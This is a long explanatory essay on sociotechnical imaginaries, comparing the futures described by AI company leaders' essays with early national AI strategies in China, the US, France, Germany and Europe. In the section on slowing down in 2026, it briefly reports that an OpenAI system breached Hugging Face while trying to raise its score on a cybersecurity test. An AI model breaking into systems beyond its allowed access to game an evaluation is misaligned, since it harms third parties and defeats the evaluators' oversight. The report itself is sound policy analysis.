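# How corporate visions of advanced AI become embedded in national strategies

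## What are sociotechnical imaginaries and national AI strategies?

A national AI strategy is an official document in which a government sets out what artificial intelligence (AI) will mean for the country and what it intends to do about it. Dozens of governments have published one since 2017. Over the same period, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have published their own accounts of where the technology is heading. Officials may have borrowed their description of AI's future from these companies, or they may have arrived at it by themselves. The companies may also have fitted their story to what officials already wanted to hear. The resulting documents can look much the same in each case.

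Researchers in science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another, asked this kind of question about other technologies long before chatbots. One of their main tools is the "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared and publicly performed vision, taken up by institutions, of a desirable society attainable through science and technology. The idea has spread widely. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025) reviewed 306 articles from 150 journals that used it substantively between 2011 and 2021. Energy was the most common subject, and AI belonged to a smaller cluster on data and digital technology.

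### Two definitions of one term

The term "sociotechnical imaginary" has two definitions, which later writers sometimes conflate. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim (2009), in *Containing the Atom*, coined it for the forms of social life and social order that a collective imagines and that are reflected in how a particular nation designs and carries out its scientific or technological projects. They associated imaginaries with active uses of state power, such as choosing development priorities, allocating funds and building infrastructure. Richter (2026), in *Negotiating the future of AI*, uses this link to state power to distinguish an imaginary from a "frame" or "narrative", terms that scholars use mainly for how people talk about a technology.

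Jasanoff rewrote the definition for *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, the 2015 book she edited with Kim. She now defines an imaginary as a vision of a desirable future that a group shares, institutions have made stable and people perform in public. It rests on shared ideas of how to live together, which advances in science and technology make attainable and which in turn support further advances. The definition no longer refers to the nation, and companies, social movements and professional societies can now also develop and spread imaginaries. Most of the book's chapters still follow national lines, as Matthew Paskins observed in his 2017 review for the British Society for Literature and Science, but one of the exceptions deals with a company's imaginary of a genetically modified crop.

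Under the 2009 definition, researchers studying AI can consider a company's vision of the future only as it appears in a state's own projects. The 2015 definition allows a company to hold an imaginary itself, so researchers can also ask whether that imaginary moved from the company to the state. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), a study of essays by the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, relies on the 2015 definition and quotes it word for word, but credits it to the 2009 article.

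Even under the broader definition, the vision of one person or a small group becomes an imaginary only when others have, in Jasanoff's phrase, "communally adopted" it. The Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* gives a more practical test, that other people must come to share the vision and start working to make it real.

In *The voyages of concepts*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2021) asks at what point many individuals who have influenced one another and come to agree become a community that has adopted something. He doubts that this threshold helps explain how visions spread, because he suspects that scholars apply the word "communal" to whatever has already spread. He also points out that the parts of the definition can vary independently. For example, ministers might perform a vision of AI in every speech and write it into the budget while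 most of the public shares none of it.

Both objections seem right, but researchers can get round them by looking at things that leave a record. Mager and Katzenbach (2021), in *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology*, separate imaginaries from fleeting visions and partisan ideas. According to Richter, they look for resonance among groups, the allocation of resources and adoption into practice. Budgets and working practices are much easier to check than resonance, which is hard to measure.

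### Nuclear power in the United States and South Korea

Jasanoff and Kim built the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries on a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Both countries had long linked nuclear power to their ideas of the nation, but in very different ways. In the United States, the governing idea was containment, and the state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control. The South Korean government was guided by the idea of "atoms for development". It imported nuclear technology to build up the country and made that purpose part of its science and politics.

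Insurance law is one place where the contrast shows. South Korea and the United States both capped what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. South Korea's cap was 3 billion won in 1975, about 6.2 million US dollars. The government doubled it in 1987 and raised it to 50 billion won in 2001, but according to Jasanoff and Kim, even that was far below the American total of 10 billion dollars. Both caps protected the industry, but American legislators seem to have had a much bigger accident in mind.

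Waste is another case. The US Department of Energy has taken pains to design permanent markers for a repository in New Mexico that holds waste from the weapons programme, to warn off people who might one day dig there by accident. The South Korean government, looking for a region to host its own waste, presented the repository as regional development. It offered a special subsidy of 300 million dollars and a storage fee of 8.5 million dollars a year, and promised to move a nuclear company's headquarters to the region.

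South Korea also wrote its vision into its constitution. When President Park Chung Hee issued an authoritarian constitution in 1972 to extend his time in office, he added an article to the chapter on the economy that called for promoting science and technology to develop the national economy. According to Jasanoff and Kim, the two imaginaries then supported very different responses to the same shocks, including the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 and the spread of the anti-nuclear movement.

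The comparison with South Korea cannot fully separate the effect of a vision from the effect of being poor and short of energy, because South Korea was a much poorer country and bought its first reactors abroad. *The governance of sociotechnical transformations to sustainability* (Beck, Jasanoff and colleagues, 2021) avoids some of this problem by comparing Britain and Germany, two rich democracies with comparable industries. British governments planned a nuclear revival as part of their route to zero-carbon electricity, while Germany built its energy transition on renewables. Beck and colleagues trace the split to deeper differences in what state and society expect of each other. They also warn against assuming that any country has a single imaginary, since several compete within each one.

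The nuclear cases do show that the technology did not determine how governments used or regulated it. Fission works the same way in South Korea and the United States, but officials in the two countries gave it different purposes and wrote different rules for it.

### How a small group's vision spreads

Most imaginaries begin with a small group. In his work on synthetic biology, Stephen Hilgartner introduced the term "vanguard vision" for a future imagined by a small group close to a technology, before wider society or the state has adopted it. Barkett stresses that members of a vanguard claim the authority to say which futures are possible and which are desirable, and that others accept this claim because the members are building the technology. An essay by the head of an AI company fits this description well, but whether it is also part of an imaginary depends on whether others adopt its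 vision.

Jasanoff describes how a personal vision becomes a collective imaginary in four stages, which she calls origins, embedding, resistance and extension. Her book's example of an origin is the vision of Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and colonial politician. He wanted a southern Africa based on mining, agriculture and the physical separation of people by race. According to the BSLS review, William Kelleher Storey's chapter traces how this vision grew into a collective imaginary and supplied the infrastructure of the racist state in the twentieth century.

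Embedding is the stage at which people attach a vision to tangible things and familiar customs. In Rwanda after the genocide, Paul Kagame promoted information technology as the main future source of jobs and wealth, and his government carried out the plan from the top down. When one public computer centre opened, schoolchildren performed their own comic sketch about how computers would change their lives. In AI policy, the signs of embedding are budgets, rules and organisations. A funded agency is harder to drop than a phrase in a minister's speech because its staff will defend it.

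Companies can also promote sociotechnical imaginaries. Hendriks and colleagues point to research on the "smart city", a vision that IBM and Cisco promoted with a story that cities were in crisis and technology would save them.

Resistance may be criticism, protest or a counter-vision, meaning a different account of what the technology is for, who should own it, or whether to build it at all. Hendriks and colleagues review one case, a conflict over coal, in which supporters spoke of secure domestic energy and economic growth, while a growing opposition had a different idea of the energy future.

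Extension is the stage at which a vision spreads to new places and lasts, and the vision usually changes as it spreads. Sebastian Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff studied three countries that set out to copy the "MIT model" of innovation. British policymakers treated it as a local cluster around Cambridge University that would restore national leadership. Portugal turned it into a nationwide network for catching up with richer countries, and Singapore made it part of a strategy of global alliances for a state with very little land. The case is relevant to comparing AI documents because it shows that governments can borrow heavily from a common source and still end up with different policies.

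Most histories also do not follow these stages neatly. A study of negative emissions technologies (methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air) in Sweden found that experts and some policymakers had accepted the vision but the wider public had not. Hendriks and colleagues use this study to argue that visions do not become imaginaries automatically or in a linear way. A vision of AI could likewise win over experts and some policymakers but not the wider public.

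### Promises that help to fulfil themselves

The sociology of expectations, a related body of work, deals with a shorter timescale and more specific claims. Its central idea is that expectations are "performative", meaning that stating them helps bring about what they describe. In 2006, Mads Borup and colleagues called expectations generative because they guide activity, lend legitimacy, attract interest and encourage investment.

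The process starts when a laboratory or company announces what a technology will soon do. Investors and ministries fund it, partly for fear of missing out, and the money and prestige attract skilled people. Their results make the original promise look more credible, which brings in more funding. In *Talking AI into Being*, a comparison of early national AI strategies, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) add that a bold promise can quickly become a necessity, putting the people who made or repeated it under pressure to deliver.

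An expectation makes its own fulfilment more likely, but many promises still fail. AI went through several "winters", periods when disappointment followed hype and funding dried up.

Expectations about a technology are often part of a larger imaginary. In Germany, industry associations promoted "Industry 4.0", a programme for digitally connected manufacturing, by explaining to member companies what they needed it for and helping them justify particular purchases. The expectations they promoted were part of an imaginary about the country's industrial future and its place in the world. Hendriks and colleagues argue that this imaginary helps determine which promises people take seriously.

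The two schools disagree about what needs explaining. Beck and colleagues object that sociologists of the future tend to treat a vision as a force acting on a project from outside. They want to explain the vision itself, which they hold a society generates from its own history and commitments. If they are right, no government can simply import a company's account of AI. The account would catch on where it matched something that officials and voters already believed, and some apparent copying would be the company and the government drawing on the same national ideas. If expectations can instead shape a project from outside, a well-placed promise from a credible company might be enough for its account to catch on.

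### What a national AI strategy contains

Bareis and Katzenbach call national AI strategies a hybrid of policy and discourse. In most of them, a government sketches a broad vision of society with AI, allocates money to research, lists the policies and regulations it has already issued, and sets a timetable for further measures.

The label "national AI strategy" covers very different kinds of text. Those that Bareis and Katzenbach collected include a 2017 plan from China, Germany's strategy of November 2018, a French expert report together with a speech by President Macron, and, from the United States, a 2019 executive order and the summary of a White House summit with industry.

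A national strategy mostly records what a government intends. Courts can't enforce it as they can a statute, and the next government can revise or drop it without waiting for the legislature. The Trump administration, for example, took a substantially different line on AI after the 2016 election. The distinction is not absolute, since an executive order does bind federal agencies. But a statement in a strategy is weak evidence that a vision has become embedded until someone has funded it, legislated for it or hired people to carry it out.

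The Harvard STS Program suggests that imagined futures help governments justify new investment in science and technology, and that the resulting advances make the state look like a responsible steward of the public good. This may explain why a government would put a grand vision into a national AI strategy instead of only a spending plan. A ready-made vision from a successful company could serve that purpose well.

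Two ways of presenting AI matter when comparing companies and states. One is the inevitability frame, in which a writer presents AI's arrival, pace or form as settled. On this view, a country can choose only how to adapt or whether to lead.

Writers who use the empowerment frame present AI as a tool that gives each individual new abilities. They describe the benefits as coming from personal access to the tool, and they tend to overlook the question of who should own it.

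## What futures do the leading AI companies describe?

The heads of the leading AI companies have described their visions in essays for the general public. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* the next month. In 2025 Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published *Personal Superintelligence*. The same year, Microsoft set up a team under Mustafa Suleyman to build "humanist superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

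The inevitability and empowerment frames appear in most of these texts. Each frame combines several claims, which are worth separating because a government can repeat one in its strategy and ignore the others.

### What is coming, and how soon

The inevitability frame starts from the claim that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone decides. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can turn back. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay about AI's risks, that humanity is entering a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable".

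Amodei is warier of claims that disaster is inevitable. He calls the conviction that AI will doom humanity "a false and self-fulfilling belief". A shared conviction that AI's arrival is certain could also be self-fulfilling.

The companies also claim that advanced AI will come soon. In a 2024 essay, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away. By 2025 he had a rough timetable, with agents doing real cognitive work that year, systems finding novel insights in 2026, and perhaps useful robots in 2027. Amodei hedges more, writing that powerful AI could be one or two years away or considerably further off. But if the trend holds, he thinks AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.

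Such forecasts can be accurate and still belong to the inevitability frame. What matters is whether the writer acknowledges that people could decide otherwise.

A less obvious claim is that advanced AI will take the form of a general model run at scale in a datacentre. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model that is probably similar to today's large language models but smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could work alone on a task for weeks, and its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". AI could instead take the form of many specialised tools, or of modest models that universities and hospitals run themselves, but neither would need a datacentre on that scale.

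The form AI takes matters for public budgets. If AI means a few enormous general models, a country that wants its own needs chips, datacentres and a lot of electricity. Altman warns in *The Intelligence Age* that if "we" build too little infrastructure, people will fight wars over AI and it will become "mostly a tool for rich people".

The last of the four claims in the frame is that rivals will build advanced AI if we do not. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, as quoted by Lockwood, Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain and scaling up quickly. This claim probably requires the least faith from a politician, because a minister who doubts that superintelligence is near may still not want to be the person who let another country build it first. Altman does not use the argument in *The Gentle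 Singularity*, which names no rival state.

### Who benefits

The empowerment frame begins with a personal assistant for everyone. Fast Company Middle East summarises Altman's 2024 offer as a team of virtual experts for each person, with tutors for any subject, help with healthcare and the ability to create any software they can imagine. In *The Gentle Singularity* he writes that the industry is building "a brain for the world" that will be highly personalised and easy to use. Zuckerberg built his whole essay around the promise of a personal superintelligence that would help people with their own goals. He contrasted Meta with competitors that, he said, wanted a centrally run AI to take over all valuable work.

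Another claim is that people will benefit from advanced AI by having access to it. In a statement of its principles, OpenAI contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and hold the power with one in which power is decentralised among people. It prefers the second and says it wants to get "truly general AI" to as many people as it can.

The step from access to benefit seems weak. Someone who uses a model over the internet gains a new ability, but has no say over the company that runs the model, sets its price and can withdraw it. Fast Company Middle East raised a related objection, that AI seemed more likely to concentrate intelligence among the few people with the resources and skills to apply it. OpenAI does go beyond access in a text on broad benefit, where it lists privacy, affordability, open ecosystems and public oversight, and says that many communities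 and countries should be able to build AI and hold power. So "access equals benefit" simplifies the company's position, though its slogans could easily give readers that impression.

In a passage Lockwood quotes, Amodei fears that those "least able to make good decisions" will opt out of technology that would improve their decisions, and may become a "dystopian underclass". He is concerned about inequality here, but he barely allows that someone might have a good reason not to use AI.

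The frame also includes the claim that users decide how AI is used. Altman wants them to have "a lot of freedom, within broad bounds society has to decide on". In another 2025 essay, which The Decoder reviewed, he accepted that empowering individuals involves trade-offs with safety and said OpenAI should lean further towards empowerment as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. More recently, OpenAI wrote in an introduction to its work on "AI futures" that individuals have too much power if any malicious person can easily harm millions of people, and too little if they lack broad access to their tools and control over them. But users decide what to do with an AI system after a company has decided what to build.

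Microsoft's version focuses less on the individual. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*, Suleyman described advanced capabilities that "work for, in service of, people and humanity", along with safety guardrails. This phrase would be hard to trace in a national strategy because almost any government would say the same of almost any technology.

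The table restates the seven claims as positions that a government might take.

| Frame | Company claim | Matching position in a national strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | Advanced AI will arrive | The country can adapt or lead, but cannot decline |
| Inevitability | It will arrive soon | The decisive period is the next few years |
| Inevitability | It will take this form | AI policy is mainly about large general models and the datacentres, chips and power they need |
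| Inevitability | Rivals will build it if we do not | Slowing down would hand the lead to a competitor |
| Empowerment | Everyone gets a personal assistant | Each citizen, pupil or worker should have an AI helper |
| Empowerment | Access equals benefit | The number of users is a measure of success |
| Empowerment | The user decides | Individuals choose how to use AI, and companies choose what to build |

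### Barkett's comparison of two essays

Barkett read *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* closely to see what each author included, left out and took for granted. He chose them because they belong to the same genre and appeared within weeks of each other, but their authors lead competing companies with different cultures and attitudes to risk. He found four rhetorical operations in both.

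He calls one of them the self-exemption move, in which a writer distances himself from AI hype and then adds to it. Amodei, for example, says he dislikes it when company leaders talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", but then predicts cures for most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan.

"Teleological naturalization" means presenting the results of particular decisions as the next step in history. Barkett's shortest example is Altman's phrase "deep learning worked", which condenses decades of competing research programmes and very large, risky investments.

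In "qualified acknowledgment", a writer admits a risk and moves on before it can affect the argument. Altman concedes that the story will not be entirely positive, "but the upside is so tremendous" that we owe it to ourselves to work out how to handle the risks. In "implicit indispensability", a writer implies that the company is necessary to the future without presenting it as a business. Amodei mentions Anthropic only once after his opening sentence, as a collaborator on a "computational democracy project", yet the future he describes depends on someone building what Anthropic builds. Neither Altman nor Amodei discusses competitors, revenue or investors.

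The evidence that AI is portrayed as inevitable is stronger in Altman's essay than in Amodei's. Barkett's main example from Amodei is a passage that presents the rule of law and democracy as the direction humanity was already heading. This claim is more about politics than about AI's arrival, and Amodei qualifies it with the words "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

Barkett may also be too quick to dismiss Amodei's caveats. He counts a caveat as real only if it narrows the claims that follow. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data, and his central estimate is that AI will speed up biological discovery at least tenfold. Barkett grants that the list is a serious attempt at analysis, but thinks it mainly makes optimistic numbers look calculated. That criticism has some merit, since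 Amodei is also open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years. Still, a reader could reasonably think the caveats had narrowed his claim to the tenfold figure.

Another explanation is that the essays are investor signalling. Talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation, and talk of curing disease helps it with regulators. Barkett calls this reading "not wrong" but incomplete, because it treats the company's interests as fixed before anyone starts writing. In his view, a chief executive who writes about the future of civilisation also helps create a new role, the authorised steward of humanity's technological future, and the essay then appears to express that steward's interests. If he is right, stricter disclosure rules would not solve the problem, because the company's authority comes partly from the vision itself.

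It is hard to see how anyone could test this reply with the essays alone, because a chief executive who wanted only to reassure investors might write the same text. The difference would show in how readers respond, for instance in whether officials start treating the companies as stewards, but Barkett says he does not study reception. He describes the essays as attempts to establish an imaginary and does not claim that they succeeded.

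Barkett also argues that the companies' shared position pushes their leaders towards this kind of writing, since two rivals would otherwise have reason to sound different. This is a reasonable hypothesis at best, because it is based on two texts and no comparable company that writes differently. He accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity.

### The companies' own case

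The companies have arguments for their place in these futures. Amodei (2026) makes his most fully in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the best way to speed up medical research. He soon came to see serious risks too, but he argues that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, and on how societies govern them, so they are not fixed. Since many organisations can build powerful AI, he concluded that a careful company could make the world safer than it would be without it.

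He proposes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

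OpenAI's argument relies more on distribution. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman proposes first solving alignment, so that AI systems reliably act on what people want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company ...". According to The Decoder, he also defends releasing products early and often, so that society and the technology can develop together.

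Both cases depend on things that outsiders can't easily check. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that the recruitment effect is real. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic also draws other companies into a race to superintelligence, and that this is a poor trade if safety practices at the "top" are still badly inadequate. Mowshowitz also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can have some of this influence from second place.

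### Slowing down in 2026

Barkett observed that the 2024 essays do not describe any future in which AI develops at a different pace. The two companies have since published descriptions of such futures.

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving at "lightning pace" while political institutions lagged behind like Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. At about the same time, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. It gave few details, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told *Scientific American* that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

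In July, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking for government support for an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. After an OpenAI system breached the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, Altman said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

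On 30 November both companies made proposals. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

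He also proposed a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, modelled how much these measures would slow AI development. Because the company's other research would continue during the six-week delay, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. If developers kept to the 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research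 by about two weeks, while the 60-to-90-day wait would postpone it by about two months. All these figures are highly uncertain, but the six-week delay, the most prominent of the measures, appears to have the smallest effect.

OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that AI "should maximize human empowerment", which they give as their reason both to keep building AI and to set these limits. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they also say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

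Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out that perplexity covers only pretraining. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models continued to become more capable.

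Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about learning technology, was blunter in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post. He called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Even so, both companies now treat the pace of AI as something people can choose, and OpenAI says it would give up superintelligence altogether in some circumstances. Anthropic still presents the arrival of advanced AI as inevitable. Amodei calls stopping or pausing its development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. A government that adopted this newer vision might write about careful pacing while still treating the arrival of advanced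 AI as settled.

The companies also remain central, although Amodei now argues for this openly. He barely mentioned Anthropic in 2024, but in 2026 he cites its recruits, the revenue it has given up and its commercial lead as evidence that the world is better off with Anthropic near the front. His proposals would still take some decisions away from companies. He wants the government to be able to stop companies from releasing dangerous models, or from training or using them internally, and he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but has not said how society would make that decision.

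Until a legislature acts, the companies decide for themselves when to slow down. Amodei, for example, writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that an earlier slowdown at Anthropic was a good first step, but he asked for predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

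## How did the first national AI strategies describe the future?

China's government issued its *Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017, seven years before Altman and Amodei published the essays that Barkett compared. Bareis and Katzenbach studied 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all but one from 2017 to 2020, to learn how governments made a vague and disputed technology seem like a certain future.

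The researchers used interpretive discourse analysis, which focuses more on the structure of an argument than on the policies it supports. They read every document closely, regardless of country, and noted recurring themes. Then they grouped the themes into building blocks and worked out how the blocks formed a story. This approach is good for showing how a text persuades, but it doesn't measure how often the Chinese government called AI inevitable, or how much of the German strategy dealt with routine matters such as research grants.

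The comparison also mixes different kinds of documents. Two of the five American texts are military planning documents from the Department of Defense, while the French texts include a speech by President Macron at the Collège de France, a research institution in Paris.

### The shared story

In all four countries, leaders described AI as a force that nobody chose. Some presented it as a break with the past. Macron said that the revolution would not come in 50 or 60 years, because "it is happening today". Others presented it as a continuation of a long history of progress. Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser in the Trump White House, placed it alongside earlier American advances in oil and medicine. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that both versions leave out the people who decide what to build, which makes it seem that society can only adapt.

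The strategies then use international competition to present AI as necessary for the country as well as inevitable. The German government warned in its High-Tech Strategy that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". The US Department of Defense wrote that failure to adopt AI would reduce access to markets and contribute to "a decline in our prosperity and standard of living". This framing makes anyone who doubts AI seem to be putting the country's income and security at risk.

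The leaders also admit that they do not know what will happen. Kratsios spoke of "new industries we can't yet imagine", and the Chinese government hoped that AI would help with an ageing population and environmental limits. Bareis and Katzenbach think this vagueness is useful to politicians, because people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they fear a bleak future and are less likely to ask awkward questions if they hope for a bright one.

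Uncertainty about the future gives leaders an opportunity to take a leading role. Macron told his audience "you can count on me" to build "the true renaissance that Europe needs". The Chinese government called for "a spirit of hammering nails" and wanted officials to "carry out the blueprint to the end". In the United States, Kratsios assigned this role jointly to industry, universities and government.

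Bareis and Katzenbach find this ending somewhat inconsistent with the beginning, since it is hard to see what a leader can steer if the technology is unstoppable. The inconsistency may be smaller than they suggest. The inevitability frame usually combines two compatible beliefs, that AI will arrive whatever a government does and that the government can influence which industries use AI and under what rules.

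### Four national visions

The story led to a different vision in each country. The German government focused on manufacturing and wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a mark of quality, with ethical principles built in. The French government had a humanist vision and chose fields such as early disease detection, medical care in areas with too few doctors, and zero-emission urban transport. In the United States, the Trump administration trusted the free market and promised to remove barriers to innovation "wherever and whenever we can".

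The Chinese government saw AI partly as a way to keep social order, and wanted systems that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". This monitoring sounds a lot like the "Orwellian syndrome" Macron had warned of, in which technology stops serving freedom and becomes a means of control.

In *The making of AI society*, Köstler and Ossewaarde (2021) looked more closely at Germany, analysing 19 government documents and 47 newspaper articles from March 2018 to November 2019. They concluded that the AI future the government described largely recreated the country's industrial past. Ministers spoke of putting citizens first, but they also wanted AI business models to become "new top exports". They left much of the rule-making to industry, writing that "developing standards is primarily up to the private sector, not the state". The newspapers mostly repeated the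 government's account, although some journalists criticised it and asked for alternatives.

Hälterlein's *Imagining and Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls the German approach "the ordoliberal way". Ordoliberalism is a German school of economic thought in which the state sets the framework for the market and private firms compete within it. That part of the vision is unlikely to have come from an American company's essay.

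Other researchers think the differences between countries are easy to exaggerate. Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, coded 31 documents from the United States, China and the EU from 2015 to 2023. They found that all three described AI as a tool for solving society's problems, treated its risks as manageable, and saw it as a military capability. The three still differed in some ways. The EU, for example, put more weight on human oversight, while American officials were keener on people and machines working as a team.

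The two studies are compatible because they compare at different levels. Agreement that AI is useful, with manageable risks, is not very informative, since most governments see civil aviation the same way. The military similarity is more informative, and Bareis and Katzenbach's sketches of France and Germany leave it out. But Schmid and colleagues treat the EU as a single actor, which hides any contrast between the two countries.

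A strategy also presents only the government's view. Richter studies how different groups in society shape visions of AI in Germany, the United States and China. A ministry's document may leave out much of what those groups want.

### Did spending lock the visions in?

Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments backed the futures they described with money and rules. Funding creates projects, infrastructure and organisations that make it harder to change direction. Leaders also stake their reputations on that direction.

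Bareis and Katzenbach write cautiously that this process "might even lead to lock-in effects down the road", and they expect resistance and setbacks, from patent disputes to the sudden fall of a government. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) restates the argument more firmly, as a self-reinforcing effect in which investments have to produce returns and promises have to be fulfilled. But Bareis and Katzenbach analysed the strategies and did not track the spending that followed, so lock-in is better read as a prediction than as a finding.

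According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Financial Sector*, Germany's 2018 strategy included 100 new professorships, 12 centres and "application hubs", more venture capital and a new agency for disruptive technologies. A professorship can outlast several governments, but it locks in research on AI in general. A professor of machine learning can work on factory robots or chatbots for the same salary.

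*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a project funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), describes the German measures as an attempt to start catching up in a field dominated by large technology companies from outside Europe. A country could spend heavily on its own vision and still end up depending on those companies.

The American evidence is mixed. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research where Katzenbach has worked, notes that the Trump administration reported looser rules for self-driving cars, drones and medical diagnostics, and growth of more than 40% in unclassified federal spending on AI research since 2015, when it stood at 1.1 billion dollars. Some of that growth may have come before the administration's vision, since Trump took office in 2017. Bareis and Katzenbach see the same narrative continuing under Biden, whose administration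 wrote in June 2021 that American prosperity "hinges on foundational investments in our technological leadership".

### Fear and hope in 22 European strategies

Four countries are a small sample, and they include the two largest AI powers. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) examines 22 strategies from 21 European countries, including small ones such as Malta and Iceland. Governments published them between September 2017 and February 2020, and they total 1,068 pages. The researchers also interviewed three policy experts who had helped write or publicise strategies, and one team member took part in three national drafting committees over six months.

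Researchers found three narratives in the first national AI strategies. In one, governments attach values such as fairness and human control to AI, which makes developing it a moral project as well as a technical one. In another, they tie AI to national identity and everyday life. The Czech government, for instance, credited the Czech writer Karel Čapek with the word "robot", and the Finnish government reminded readers that they already asked Siri for advice.

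The third narrative pairs fear with hope to make action seem urgent. The Belgian government wrote that AI "can set us free", and soon afterwards warned that Belgium was "at risk of falling behind". Bucher and colleagues add that such warnings persuade only people who already accept that AI is coming. They describe a "comply or perish" tone throughout the strategies, which present AI as a tide or a global race and treat policy as managing something already in motion.

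A computer analysis of the wording produced similar results. The strategies used more positive than negative language overall, but most contained both. The Austrian and Icelandic strategies had unusually many negative sentences, while the German one was more neutral. This kind of software scores words and simple patterns, so it would probably rate a passage about cyber threats as fearful even if its tone was calm.

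The advisers interviewed by Bucher and colleagues were fairly open about their aims. One said that the purpose was to create "something like a political mandate for action". Another recalled that in one country the president had imposed the rhetoric. The same adviser said one strategy was about the fear of missing the fourth industrial revolution, and another about the wish to become a regional innovation hub. However, there were only three interviews, and the researchers did not measure what readers felt.

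Some of the similarity among European strategies has a bureaucratic explanation. In December 2018 the European Commission published a coordinated plan that required every member state to have an AI strategy by mid-2019. Several missed the deadline, but officials in many countries were writing the same kind of document at about the same time and could easily have borrowed from their neighbours.

### Inevitability before the 2024 essays

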